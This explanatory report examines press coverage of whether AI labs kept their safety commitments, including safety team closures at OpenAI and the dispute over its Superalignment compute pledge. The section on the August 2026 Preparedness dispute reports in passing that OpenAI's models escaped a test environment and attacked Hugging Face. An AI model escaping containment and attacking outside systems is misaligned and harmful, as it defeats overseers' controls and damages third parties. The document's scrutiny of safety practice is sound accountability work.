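# News reporting on safety team departures and unkept safety commitments at AI labs

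## What did AI labs promise about safety, and why did reporters start checking?

Since 2024, news organisations have regularly reported on whether AI labs keep their safety promises. AI labs are companies that build the most capable general AI models. Most of the coverage is about five of them: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI division; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company in 2021 and have long presented it as the more safety-minded firm, as Huamani wrote in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

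Most of the stories are about a safety commitment, which is a public statement by a lab that it will do or refrain from doing something to reduce harm from its AI. Between 2023 and 2025, the labs made many of these commitments, almost all voluntary, while warning that their own work could end in catastrophe. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI wrote that AI much smarter than people might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction.

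Some commitments concern things anyone can look up, such as whether a document exists, while others concern internal matters such as budgets, test schedules and decisions in meetings. This is a large part of why some stories rely on a web page and others on anonymous sources.

### What the labs promised

OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, to the problem of controlling AI far more capable than people. It set up the Superalignment team for this work under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, the field concerned with making AI do what people intend. Outsiders could see that the team existed, who led it and what it published, but not how much computing power it received, which was set in internal budgets. Fortune (2024) therefore relied on a half-dozen people who knew the team's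 work when it reported that the team had received far less than OpenAI promised.

Labs also promised to test models before release. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), seven US companies committed to red-teaming major new models, which means having testers deliberately attack a model to find out what harm it can do. The companies said they would use independent experts as well as their own staff. The tests would cover help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons; hacking; control of physical systems; bias; and whether a model can copy itself. Reporters can see the release date and any results the company publishes, but only people close to the testing know how long testers had, whether they tested the version that was released, and whether anyone acted on what they found.

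Promises to let a government test AI systems are also hard to track. Around the time of the UK's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. The institute and the companies knew this, but nobody else could have worked it out from public documents.

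Labs are supposed to publish test results in a system card, or model card, which covers a model's abilities, risks and safety tests and normally comes out with the model. In the sixth commitment of the White House text, the companies effectively promised such a document, though the text does not use the term. For each significant new model in scope, they agreed to publish their safety evaluations, the model's serious limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial tests.

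A reporter can easily check whether a lab published a card on launch day, but whether a missing card breaks the commitment is open to argument. The text sets no deadline and covers only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If "current" means July 2023, the commitment covers nearly every flagship model released since then. If it means the time of each release, it covers only models more powerful than all earlier ones. Labs also write their own cards, so only a colleague of the writer can say what a card leaves out. For example, David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), was an OpenAI employee.

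A lab usually sets out its conditions for pausing in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published an early one, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels, which Anthropic adapted from the US government's rules for handling dangerous biological material. Level 2 models show early signs of dangerous abilities that are not yet of practical use. Level 3 models substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show some capacity to act on their own, and they require much stronger security and safeguards. Anthropic left level 4 undefined.

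According to Anthropic, this system "implicitly requires" it to stop training more powerful models for a time if its safety measures fall behind. The company omitted "implicitly" in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, and described a commitment to pause scaling, delay deployment, or both as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. It also called the RSP an early iteration that it expected to revise, with board approval required for any change.

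The text of a framework is public, so a reporter can compare one version with the next. But a lab's own staff judge whether a model has crossed a line, using tests they run themselves, and if the lab fails to pause when it should, there is no public trace. A lab can also remove the condition that would require a pause. A photo caption in The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) said that Anthropic had removed from its "charter", evidently meaning the RSP, a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks.

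Labs also rule out certain uses of their technology. Google's 2018 AI Principles listed weapons among the applications the company would not pursue, and labs publish usage policies that tell customers what they may not do with a model. Outsiders can compare these pages with archived copies and with the contracts a company announces. But they can't see the terms of a contract or how the customer uses the model, especially when the customer is a military. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned in March 2026 over how the company had handled a deal with the US Department of Defense, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026).

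### What they promised governments

Two sets of pledges to governments come up again and again in the coverage, and their wording matters.

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight White House commitments. These covered testing, public reports, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model), rewarding outsiders who find flaws, marking AI-generated sound and images, research on social harms, and using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

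The companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", a clause that bears directly on later stories about closed teams. The word "generally" makes this commitment almost impossible to check. The Associated Press noticed a wider gap on the day of the announcement. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but none specified who would audit the systems or hold the companies to account, according to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023).

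The Seoul commitments followed on 21 May 2024, the opening day of a summit in South Korea. Sixteen companies signed, all five of the main labs among them, as the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced. The wording, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) preserves in an archived copy, is more demanding than the White House text. Each signatory undertook to:

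- publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025;
- set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how it chose them;
- in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below those thresholds;
- assign roles and "sufficient resources" to all this.

The signatories could change their approach as the science developed, and they could withhold details whose commercial sensitivity was out of proportion to the public benefit of disclosing them. But they had to disclose and explain any change of approach, so a lab that edits its framework without announcing it may be breaking the Seoul commitments even if the edit is harmless. The text ends with a note that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but doesn't specify who should be able to do this.

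Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. They did let the public check whether each company had published a safety framework by the deadline. At one point, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, listed twelve companies with published policies, out of twenty that had by then joined. Another METR list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six signatories without a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, and recorded that IBM had only summarised its existing practices. Reporters could therefore write about a missing framework without a source inside the company, though a published framework did not by itself show whether the company followed it.

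### How the inside information gets out

Much of what only insiders know reaches print through anonymous sources. These sources are anonymous only to readers, since the reporter knows who they are and, at most large outlets, so does an editor. The *Washington Post note on use of confidential sources* (2004) requires at least one editor to know the source of anything in the paper. The New York Times made a similar rule in 2016, as Poynter (2016) reported.

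Newsrooms require more than knowing the source's name. At NPR, the US public radio network, specific senior editors must approve each use of an unnamed source. They ask whether the information matters, whether the reporter could get it any other way, whether the person is in a position to know, and what the person stands to lose, as Ashford-Grooms explained in *Who said that?* (2025). The Associated Press accepts information but not opinion from unnamed people, and routinely wants more than one independent source, according to its *When is it OK to use anonymous sources*. The Washington Post prefers two sources with first-hand knowledge but accepts a document in place of the second, according to its memo.

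Reporters identify unnamed sources by description, such as Fortune's "sources familiar with the Superalignment team's work". Readers can tell from such a phrase roughly how close the sources were to events, but not whether six sources each saw a budget or all heard the same thing from one manager, or whether any of them left on bad terms. The Post memo tells reporters to disclose such motives, but readers have to trust that an outlet followed its own rules.

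An exit agreement may keep former lab employees from speaking under their own names. A company asks departing employees to sign this contract, which may forbid them from criticizing the company. Under OpenAI's agreement, employees risked losing their vested equity until the terms became public in May 2024.

### How the stories became a regular subject

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days. Salib argued in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024) that at the time people could still see this as ordinary corporate politics. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other, and OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and Goldman and Kahn (2024) quoted the phrase in their headline, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized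 ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

Salib, a law professor, was right to argue in an opinion piece that the departures changed how the earlier crisis looked. But the piece's conclusion, that either OpenAI had turned away from safety or the people leaving were deluded, is too stark. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher and critic of OpenAI's leadership who had quit that April, later acknowledged that some remaining staff had moved to other teams and continued similar projects. The departures also changed what reporters had to work with. They now had a written promise with a number in it, less than a year old, and a growing group of former employees who could say what had happened to it. Fortune published its story about the missing compute on 21 May, the same day that OpenAI and 15 other companies signed the Seoul commitments.

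In August, Kokotajlo said on the record in Goldman (2024), *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 16 of the about 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained. Headlines soon presented new departures as part of a pattern. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) covered Miles Brundage's exit that October, and *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) covered Steven Adler's the following January. By February 2026 the coverage had spread well beyond OpenAI, and Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) treated exits from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as a single story.

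### The main episodes, 2023 to 2026

- 5 July 2023: OpenAI announces the Superalignment team and its compute pledge.
- 21 July 2023: Seven US companies make the White House commitments.
- 19 September 2023: Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board fires Sam Altman, who returns within days.
- December 2023: OpenAI publishes its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.
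- April 2024: Politico reports that three of four labs have not given the UK the testing access they agreed to.
- 17 May 2024: Jan Leike publicly criticises OpenAI's priorities after resigning, in the same week that the company closes the Superalignment team.
- 21 May 2024: Fortune reports that the team never got its compute; 16 companies sign the Seoul commitments.
- 26 August 2024: Fortune publishes Kokotajlo's count of departed safety staff.
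- October 2024: Miles Brundage leaves OpenAI.
- January 2025: Steven Adler, who has left OpenAI, calls the race to build general AI a "very risky gamble".
- February 2025: Google drops the list of ruled-out uses, weapons included, from its AI Principles.
- April 2025: The Financial Times reports that OpenAI has cut the time for safety tests from months to days.
- February 2026: Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic and Zoë Hitzig leaves OpenAI in the same week.
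- February 2026: Anthropic rewrites its RSP and drops the pledge to pause.
- March 2026: Caitlin Kalinowski resigns from OpenAI over its Pentagon deal.
- July 2026: More than 1,300 lab employees call for tools to slow automated AI development, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives*.”
- 7 or 8 September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic in a series of posts, on Monday according to Nolan and on Tuesday according to Huamani.
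- 3 October 2026: David Robinson, having quit OpenAI, writes in The Atlantic that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough".
- 9 October 2026: ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) covers the dismissal of three researchers who accuse the company of putting corporate interests above safety; OpenAI's own account, in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), is that they broke its rules for handling such information.

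## How did the press establish that safety teams had been closed?

Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Jan Leike, announced his exit on Tuesday 14 May 2024, and Leike resigned shortly afterwards. By that Friday, Wired, Bloomberg and CNBC had reported that OpenAI had closed the team.

Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*, published that Friday, credited the first confirmation to "Wired and other outlets". The exact order of the reports is hard to establish. Bloomberg had the news by 7:02 pm UTC, just after noon in San Francisco, which is the time given on an updated version of its story, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024).

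The outlets had different sources. CNBC relied on one unnamed person familiar with the situation, who said that OpenAI was moving some of the team's members to several other teams, according to eDiscovery Today (2024). Bloomberg relied on OpenAI itself. Its story, which Daily Maverick ran in full as *OpenAI Dissolves High-Profile Safety Team After Chief Scientist Sutskever’s Exit* (2024), reported that OpenAI had "effectively dissolved" the team. OpenAI said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research instead of keeping it as a standalone unit. Wired also reported that other research groups would absorb the work, according to Gizmodo (2024).

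An anonymous source and the company agreed on the central fact within hours, which is rare in this kind of story, and differed only over what to call it. Bloomberg's "effectively" was a fair hedge, but other outlets soon dropped it. The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team*, used the strongest verb, although the article's second sentence reported that the work would continue within general safety research.

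Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that OpenAI also said the integration had begun "weeks ago". If that is right, the company was already breaking up the team while Leike still worked there, and the resignations did not cause the closure, although the order of the headlines suggested that they did. But only OpenAI made this claim, and it did so after the fact.

### Why "disbanded" and "integrated" can both be accurate

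A company can abolish a team as a unit, with its own manager, members and budget, while the team's projects continue under other managers. It is then accurate to say both that the team was "disbanded" and that its people and projects were "integrated" into other teams. But a company would probably also say "integrated" if it meant to let the projects lapse. To tell a merger from a closing, a reporter needs to know who leads the work now, how many people still do it, what resources they have and which projects have survived.

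In May 2024 OpenAI told Bloomberg that John Schulman, a co-founder who specialised in large language models, would be the scientific lead for its alignment work. Schulman left for Anthropic that August.

By Daniel Kokotajlo's count, nearly half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left. Fortune (2024) named several of them, including Schulman, Todor Markov and Collin Burns. This is better evidence than most because the source is named and the departures can be checked. But Kokotajlo was counting everyone at OpenAI who worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), so his figure can't show how many Superalignment researchers stayed after the merger. Two members of that team, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, had lost their jobs before the merger, and a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI had moved Izmailov off the team before he lost his job.

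The merger made it harder to judge whether OpenAI had provided the computing power it pledged, because there was no longer a separate Superalignment allocation to compare with the pledge. Kokotajlo acknowledged that some similar work continued, so the merger was real for some researchers. However, the merged effort lost its leader within three months.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, disclosed the next closing himself in October 2024, in a message that told colleagues he was leaving and that he also posted online. His team worked on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI. *End of an Era*, a post in Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter, pointed out that the end of the team was "buried" in the announcement, and reproduced the text.

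Brundage said that the economic research staff, until recently part of AGI Readiness, would move under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. This was a merger, since the group kept its subject and got a named boss. OpenAI would distribute the rest of the team among other teams, but Fortune (2024) noted that Brundage did not specify which ones. Some of the projects would go to a new Mission Alignment team that Joshua Achiam was building.

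The newsletter Obsolete suspected that OpenAI's leaders had stopped listening to Brundage. Brundage gave a narrower reason for leaving. He wanted to publish freely, and the company's constraints had "become too much". Obsolete conceded that he might have few real grievances, and his message does not cite the team's closing as a reason for his departure.

In February 2026 the technology newsletter Platformer first reported that OpenAI had closed its Mission Alignment team after about 16 months. *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* said the company had transferred all seven employees to other teams in the preceding weeks and given Achiam the title of chief futurist. The columnist disclosed at the top of the article that his boyfriend worked at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor.

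OpenAI did not dispute that the team was gone. It attributed the change to routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company. A spokesperson said the members now did similar work in different roles, but OpenAI did not disclose which ones, Data Phoenix reported. The company also played down the team's importance, calling it "a support function to help employees and the public understand our mission".

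That description is convenient for OpenAI, but it raises a fair question about whether Mission Alignment was a safety team. The press never settled on an answer, so headline totals of "closed safety teams" depend on which teams each outlet counted. Data Phoenix counted Mission Alignment as the second "mission-focused" team that OpenAI had closed, after Superalignment. Gizmodo guessed that it was Superalignment's successor, which is doubtful because OpenAI had put Schulman in charge of Superalignment's research four months before Altman announced the new team. A later tally of dismantled safety groups in The Next Web left Mission Alignment out.

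Any projects from the earlier AGI Readiness team that moved to Achiam's team had now lost their team twice in a year and a half. Each time, the company or the departing leader could truthfully say that other teams were taking over the work. Achiam resigned in July 2026.

### Preparedness, and the July 2026 reorganisation

The Preparedness team tested OpenAI's models for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, before their public release. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up the team in 2023. In July 2024 OpenAI told staff that it was moving him to another research role. The company did not announce the move publicly. Palazzolo first reported it in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*.

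His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down just as quietly. In April 2025 Obsolete noticed a LinkedIn post in which Candela wrote that three weeks earlier he had become an "intern" on a team working on healthcare uses of AI. His profile already called him the former head of Preparedness. The newsletter then asked OpenAI for comment, and a spokesperson said that:

- Candela had worked closely on the new version of the Preparedness Framework and would probably stay involved "in some capacity";
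- a committee of staff, the Safety Advisory Group, now handled all governance, with Sandhini Agarwal as its chair;
- several teams now shared the preparedness work, including evaluations and safety mitigations.

OpenAI had said much the same about Superalignment a year before, that its leader had left and its work was spread across the company. Yet Obsolete reported a resignation from a post, not the closing of a team. That was correct on the facts available, because OpenAI had named someone to run governance and nobody had reported that the team had lost its staff. But even insiders found it hard to follow who did what. One former employee told Obsolete that they could "never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it".

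The Preparedness team kept its name, and in February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead it. In July the company changed the structure above the team. Wired reported the change from an internal memo, which is more reliable than a source's memory, but other outlets' accounts of the report differ on who wrote the memo. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* attributed the news to a memo from Mark Chen, the chief research officer, while Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* mentioned one from Johannes Heidecke, the departing head of safety systems.

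Press accounts agree that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety, and that Saachi Jain would stand in for Heidecke. No team closed under this plan. The important change was that safety and research now shared a boss, who would hear any disagreement between them before Chen did.

Other people left around the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed Heidecke, Achiam, Agarwal and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, and credited the Financial Times for the news about Bakalar. It reported these departures alongside those of the chief revenue officer and other executives as OpenAI prepared to go public. An unnamed source told Axios that the wider departures were an overdue removal of weak leaders. That may be true of some of them, but it explains little about any particular safety post.

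### The dispute of August 2026

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. This was a big story because OpenAI's models had recently escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Others quickly repeated the claim. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* attributed it to the newspaper. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, stated it as fact.

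An OpenAI spokesperson then told Engadget, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself all reported to Jain. Engadget changed its headline to *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), apologised for inaccurate information and told readers that Scandinaro's departure as head was the only change.

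The Next Web handled the denial better. In an update to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), its editors admitted that they should have sought comment before publishing. But they also compared the two accounts and found that much of the Financial Times story was not in dispute. The newspaper had reported that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI's statement described much the same arrangement. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

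Engadget's correction went too far because it replaced one side's account with the other's. OpenAI's statement named the person the research leaders report to, but it did not name a new head of Preparedness or give a staff count or budget. According to The Next Web, nobody appeared to have lost a job, and Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI. This is enough to conclude that the team lost its dedicated head and that subject leads now run the work. It would take a staff list to establish whether a Preparedness team still exists in more than name.

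### Can folding safety staff into research work?

About two weeks after the Superalignment leaders resigned, Aaron Holmes made the case in The Information for spreading safety staff across a company. Several AI safety experts had told him that separating the team from the rest of OpenAI's research might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Axios noted that Google and Meta had also spread their safety staff around and gave similar reasons. In 2026, The Next Web added that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, while specialists who sit with the engineers see problems earlier.

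Critics of these mergers told Axios that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a say in decisions. Holmes also thought there was good reason to doubt OpenAI's version. The new structure seemed to give Altman more power, and he sat on the new board committee meant to oversee safety. The objection about the committee weakened in September 2024, when OpenAI announced that Altman was no longer a member and that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it.

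The argument for merging depends on safety researchers staying and keeping their influence, so the best evidence is what happened to them. Among the leaders, Schulman lasted three months in his role, and Mądry and Candela moved to other subjects. Agarwal, who ran safety governance in 2025, had left by August 2026. Some of them might have left under any structure, but this is a lot of turnover for an arrangement that relies on individuals instead of a standing team.

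Much less is known about where the ordinary researchers went, though the argument depends more on them. CNBC's source said that OpenAI was reassigning "some" of them, Brundage's message said they were going to "other teams", and the company would not specify the Mission Alignment staff's new roles. Reporters could trace these researchers through professional profiles and the author lists of papers. In 2024, the newsletter Obsolete made a rough attempt at this using four papers that Brundage had co-written in 2019 and 2020, and found that only five of the 29 OpenAI authors were still at the company. As Obsolete acknowledged, five years is a long time at a start-up, so the result shows little without a comparison group.

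One event counts in favour of the merged structure. In early August 2026, after the reported break-up of Preparedness, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. The tests were still being run and the company acted on the results, though it has not said who made the decision.

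## Did OpenAI give its Superalignment team the computing power it pledged?

OpenAI worded its pledge in two different ways in its announcement of 5 July 2023. It first wrote that it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it pledged the same 20 per cent of the compute it had secured, "over the next four years", to the problem of aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). OpenAI called the Superalignment team its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute.

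The opening lines of the pledge suggest that the compute was for the team. The longer version ties it to a research problem, so any team working on that problem could have used it. Jan Leike, the team's co-leader, left the question open later that month when he told Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that OpenAI was committing the compute "to this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence".

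Both versions limit the pledge to computing power that OpenAI had "secured" by July 2023. The company did not say how much that was in total, or whether it included capacity ordered but not yet received. Leike posted at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount," according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

### What the team received

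On 18 May 2024, the day after Leike publicly criticised OpenAI, TechCrunch reported that the company had often refused the team's requests for even a fraction of the promised compute. TechCrunch's source was one person on the team. OODA Loop, a technology and security news site, repeated the account.

Three days later, Fortune published *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024). Kahn spoke to about six people who knew the team's work. They asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, their equity in OpenAI, or both.

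The sources said that OpenAI reviews each team's computing budget every quarter. Between reviews, researchers with a new project can ask for "flex" compute, which is extra time on the company's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. According to the sources, the Superalignment team's regular budget never came close to 20 per cent, and executives routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune.

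The refusals alone would not prove much, since researchers at an AI lab usually want more chips than they can get. But all of Kahn's sources said the team never had anything near 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Leike had already complained under his own name that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Fortune did not, however, publish a budget document or a figure for what the team received.

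The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, voted to fire Sam Altman and then stopped working at the company. In their view, Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win it more compute. Their account suggests the team may have lost out because of a power struggle. The sixth source said the team had been short of compute from the start. If so, OpenAI was failing to supply it even while Sutskever was the company's chief scientist and sat on its board.

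In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported the size of the shortfall in The New Yorker. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it had received between one and two per cent of the company's compute, according to passages from the article quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. A researcher on the team said most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputed this, but the quoted passages include no denial of the one to two per cent figure.

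Farrow and Marantz also reported that Leike took the problem to Murati, who told him to stop pressing, saying the commitment had never been realistic. This is the most damaging detail in either story because it concerns what OpenAI's leaders believed about the pledge, not only how many chips they provided. It also fits the account of Fortune's sixth source better than the accounts of the other five. However, it describes one conversation, and Murati was not speaking publicly for the company.

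There is good evidence that the team got far less computing power than its members had been led to expect. Fortune and The New Yorker published accounts nearly two years apart that agree, and Leike has supported both on the record. OpenAI gave no figure of its own in its 2024 reply to senators or in its reported response to The New Yorker. However, Fortune's six sources and The New Yorker's four may include some of the same people, so they cannot be counted as ten separate witnesses. All of them were also close to the team and likely to sympathise with it.

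### What OpenAI told the senators

In July 2024 Brian Schatz and four other US senators sent Altman twelve questions about safety and employment practices. The first question in their letter (US Senate, 2024) was whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 per cent of its computing resources to "research on AI safety". The senators cited OpenAI's announcement and Fortune's story. They asked what steps the company was taking if it did plan to, and for the actual percentage if it did not.

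BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. Kwon wrote that in July 2023 the company had committed at least a fifth of the compute "we had secured" to AI safety over several years. He added that OpenAI had "always intended" it to cover safety work throughout the company and not only the work of one team. He said the company continued to uphold it, but in that answer he did not say how much compute OpenAI had used so far.

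The longer version of the 2023 text supports Kwon's claim that the pledge was not only for one team, but not his claim that the compute was for AI safety in general. OpenAI had promised it for superintelligence alignment. In the same announcement, the company separately described its other safety work, including efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, disinformation and bias. It presented the new team's research as an addition to that work.

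The difference matters because OpenAI's other safety work was much larger than the Superalignment team's. Leike told Filan in 2023 that aligning OpenAI's current models had moved to many other teams and probably involved more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds. The Superalignment team had about 25 members when OpenAI closed it, according to Kahn. If the compute used by the larger group counts towards the pledge, OpenAI might have already met it when it was announced, without allocating any more compute.

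Kwon's claim that the pledge was "always intended" to cover safety work across the company is hard to reconcile with Murati's reported answer to Leike. If the pledge had covered that work from the beginning, she could have told him that OpenAI was already meeting it elsewhere. In Kwon's defense, the senators had asked about "AI safety", so he was answering in their terms. OpenAI's priorities had also changed by then, though his claim was about what the company intended in 2023. When Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, responded with a statement that put much more weight on testing models in development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe.

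### How much computing power was 20 per cent?

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant "20% each year for four years", "5% a year for four years", or one or two per cent a year for three years, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these differ. Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of computing a year. The last column shows what the team should have received by mid-May 2024, about ten months after the pledge.

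| Schedule (invented figures) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Due by May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | about 17 |
| 5% each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | about 4 |
| Back-loaded | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 | less than 2 |

The sentence OpenAI published could describe any of the three schedules. The 20 per cent schedule would give the team four times as much computing power overall as either of the others, and by May 2024 it would have given the team about ten times as much as the back-loaded one.

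A back-loaded schedule would fit OpenAI's plan, which was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and only then use "vast amounts of compute" to run it on a large scale. Leike told Filan that the team would want to have mostly finished building this system in about three years, so the team's greatest need for chips would have come in the fourth year.

There is little sign, though, that OpenAI had planned to provide most of the compute in 2026 and 2027. The team would presumably have known about such a schedule, and Kahn's source said nobody had told them of one. According to The New Yorker, Murati told Leike the commitment was unrealistic, which suggests she wasn't just asking him to wait.

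The New Yorker's "one to two per cent" needs converting before anyone can compare it with the pledge. It is a share of the company's compute at some point during the team's existence, whereas the pledge is a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total compute grew in the meantime, the same percentage would be worth more. To convert it, multiply the team's share by the growth in the total. With the same invented starting point of 100 units a year:

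- if the total stayed at 100, the team received 1 to 2 units a year, or 1 to 2 per cent of the July 2023 amount;
- if the total doubled to 200, it received 2 to 4 units;
- if the total tripled to 300, it received 3 to 6 units;
- if the total grew tenfold to 1,000, it received 10 to 20 units.

On the first schedule the team was due 20 units a year, so it fell far short unless OpenAI's compute grew at least tenfold in ten months, which is hard to believe. On the second schedule it was due 5 units a year, and it might have come close to that, or even passed it for a time, if the company's total compute tripled. On the back-loaded schedule it might have been ahead. So the reported share and the claim that the team never got near 20 per cent could both be true even if OpenAI was technically on course to meet its pledge.

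The age of the chips also makes the team's share harder to calculate. Farrow and Marantz's sources may have been counting chips or computing power, which can give different percentages. If a company has 100 chips and gives a team two that run at half the speed of the rest, the team has 2 per cent of the chips but only about 1 per cent of the computing power. However, OpenAI had promised only compute that it had secured by July 2023, which would become its older hardware as new chips arrived. Putting the team on the oldest cluster was a poor way to treat work that OpenAI had described as critical to its mission, but it did not in itself break the pledge.

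This arithmetic is generous to OpenAI, and thezvi rejected that kind of defence, arguing that the company had "massively broken" a promise that people had relied on. His argument has some merit. OpenAI used the announcement to recruit machine learning researchers for the new team, and Leike told The New Yorker that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool". Someone who joined or stayed at OpenAI because of the 20 per cent would not have expected to wait until 2026 for most of it. The ambiguous wording makes it harder to prove that OpenAI broke its word, but the company is still at fault for leaving its own researchers to guess, because it chose the wording and could have explained it at any time.

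### How "secured to date" dropped out of the coverage

Many outlets shortened the pledge, so few readers would have known about any of this. It began in July 2023, when the South China Morning Post reported in a headline that the new project would take up a fifth of OpenAI's compute power, although the article mentioned compute the company had "secured". Fortune's 2024 headline included "20% of its computing power", followed by "never delivered". In the article, Kahn wrote more carefully of OpenAI's "then-available" resources, but people who saw only the headline would not have known that there was a cut-off date, or that the company had more than three years left to meet the pledge.

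Some other outlets dropped the limit to computing power already secured when they retold the story. Quartz described the pledge as 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing power over four years. It also repeated two of the schedules that Kahn's source had suggested but left out the back-loaded one, which is the most favourable to OpenAI. Two years later, Tech Brew summarised The New Yorker's findings and wrote that OpenAI had pledged "a fifth of its computing power" to the team. Including the limit would have taken only a few more words, as in The Decoder's 2023 phrase "20% of today's secured computing power".

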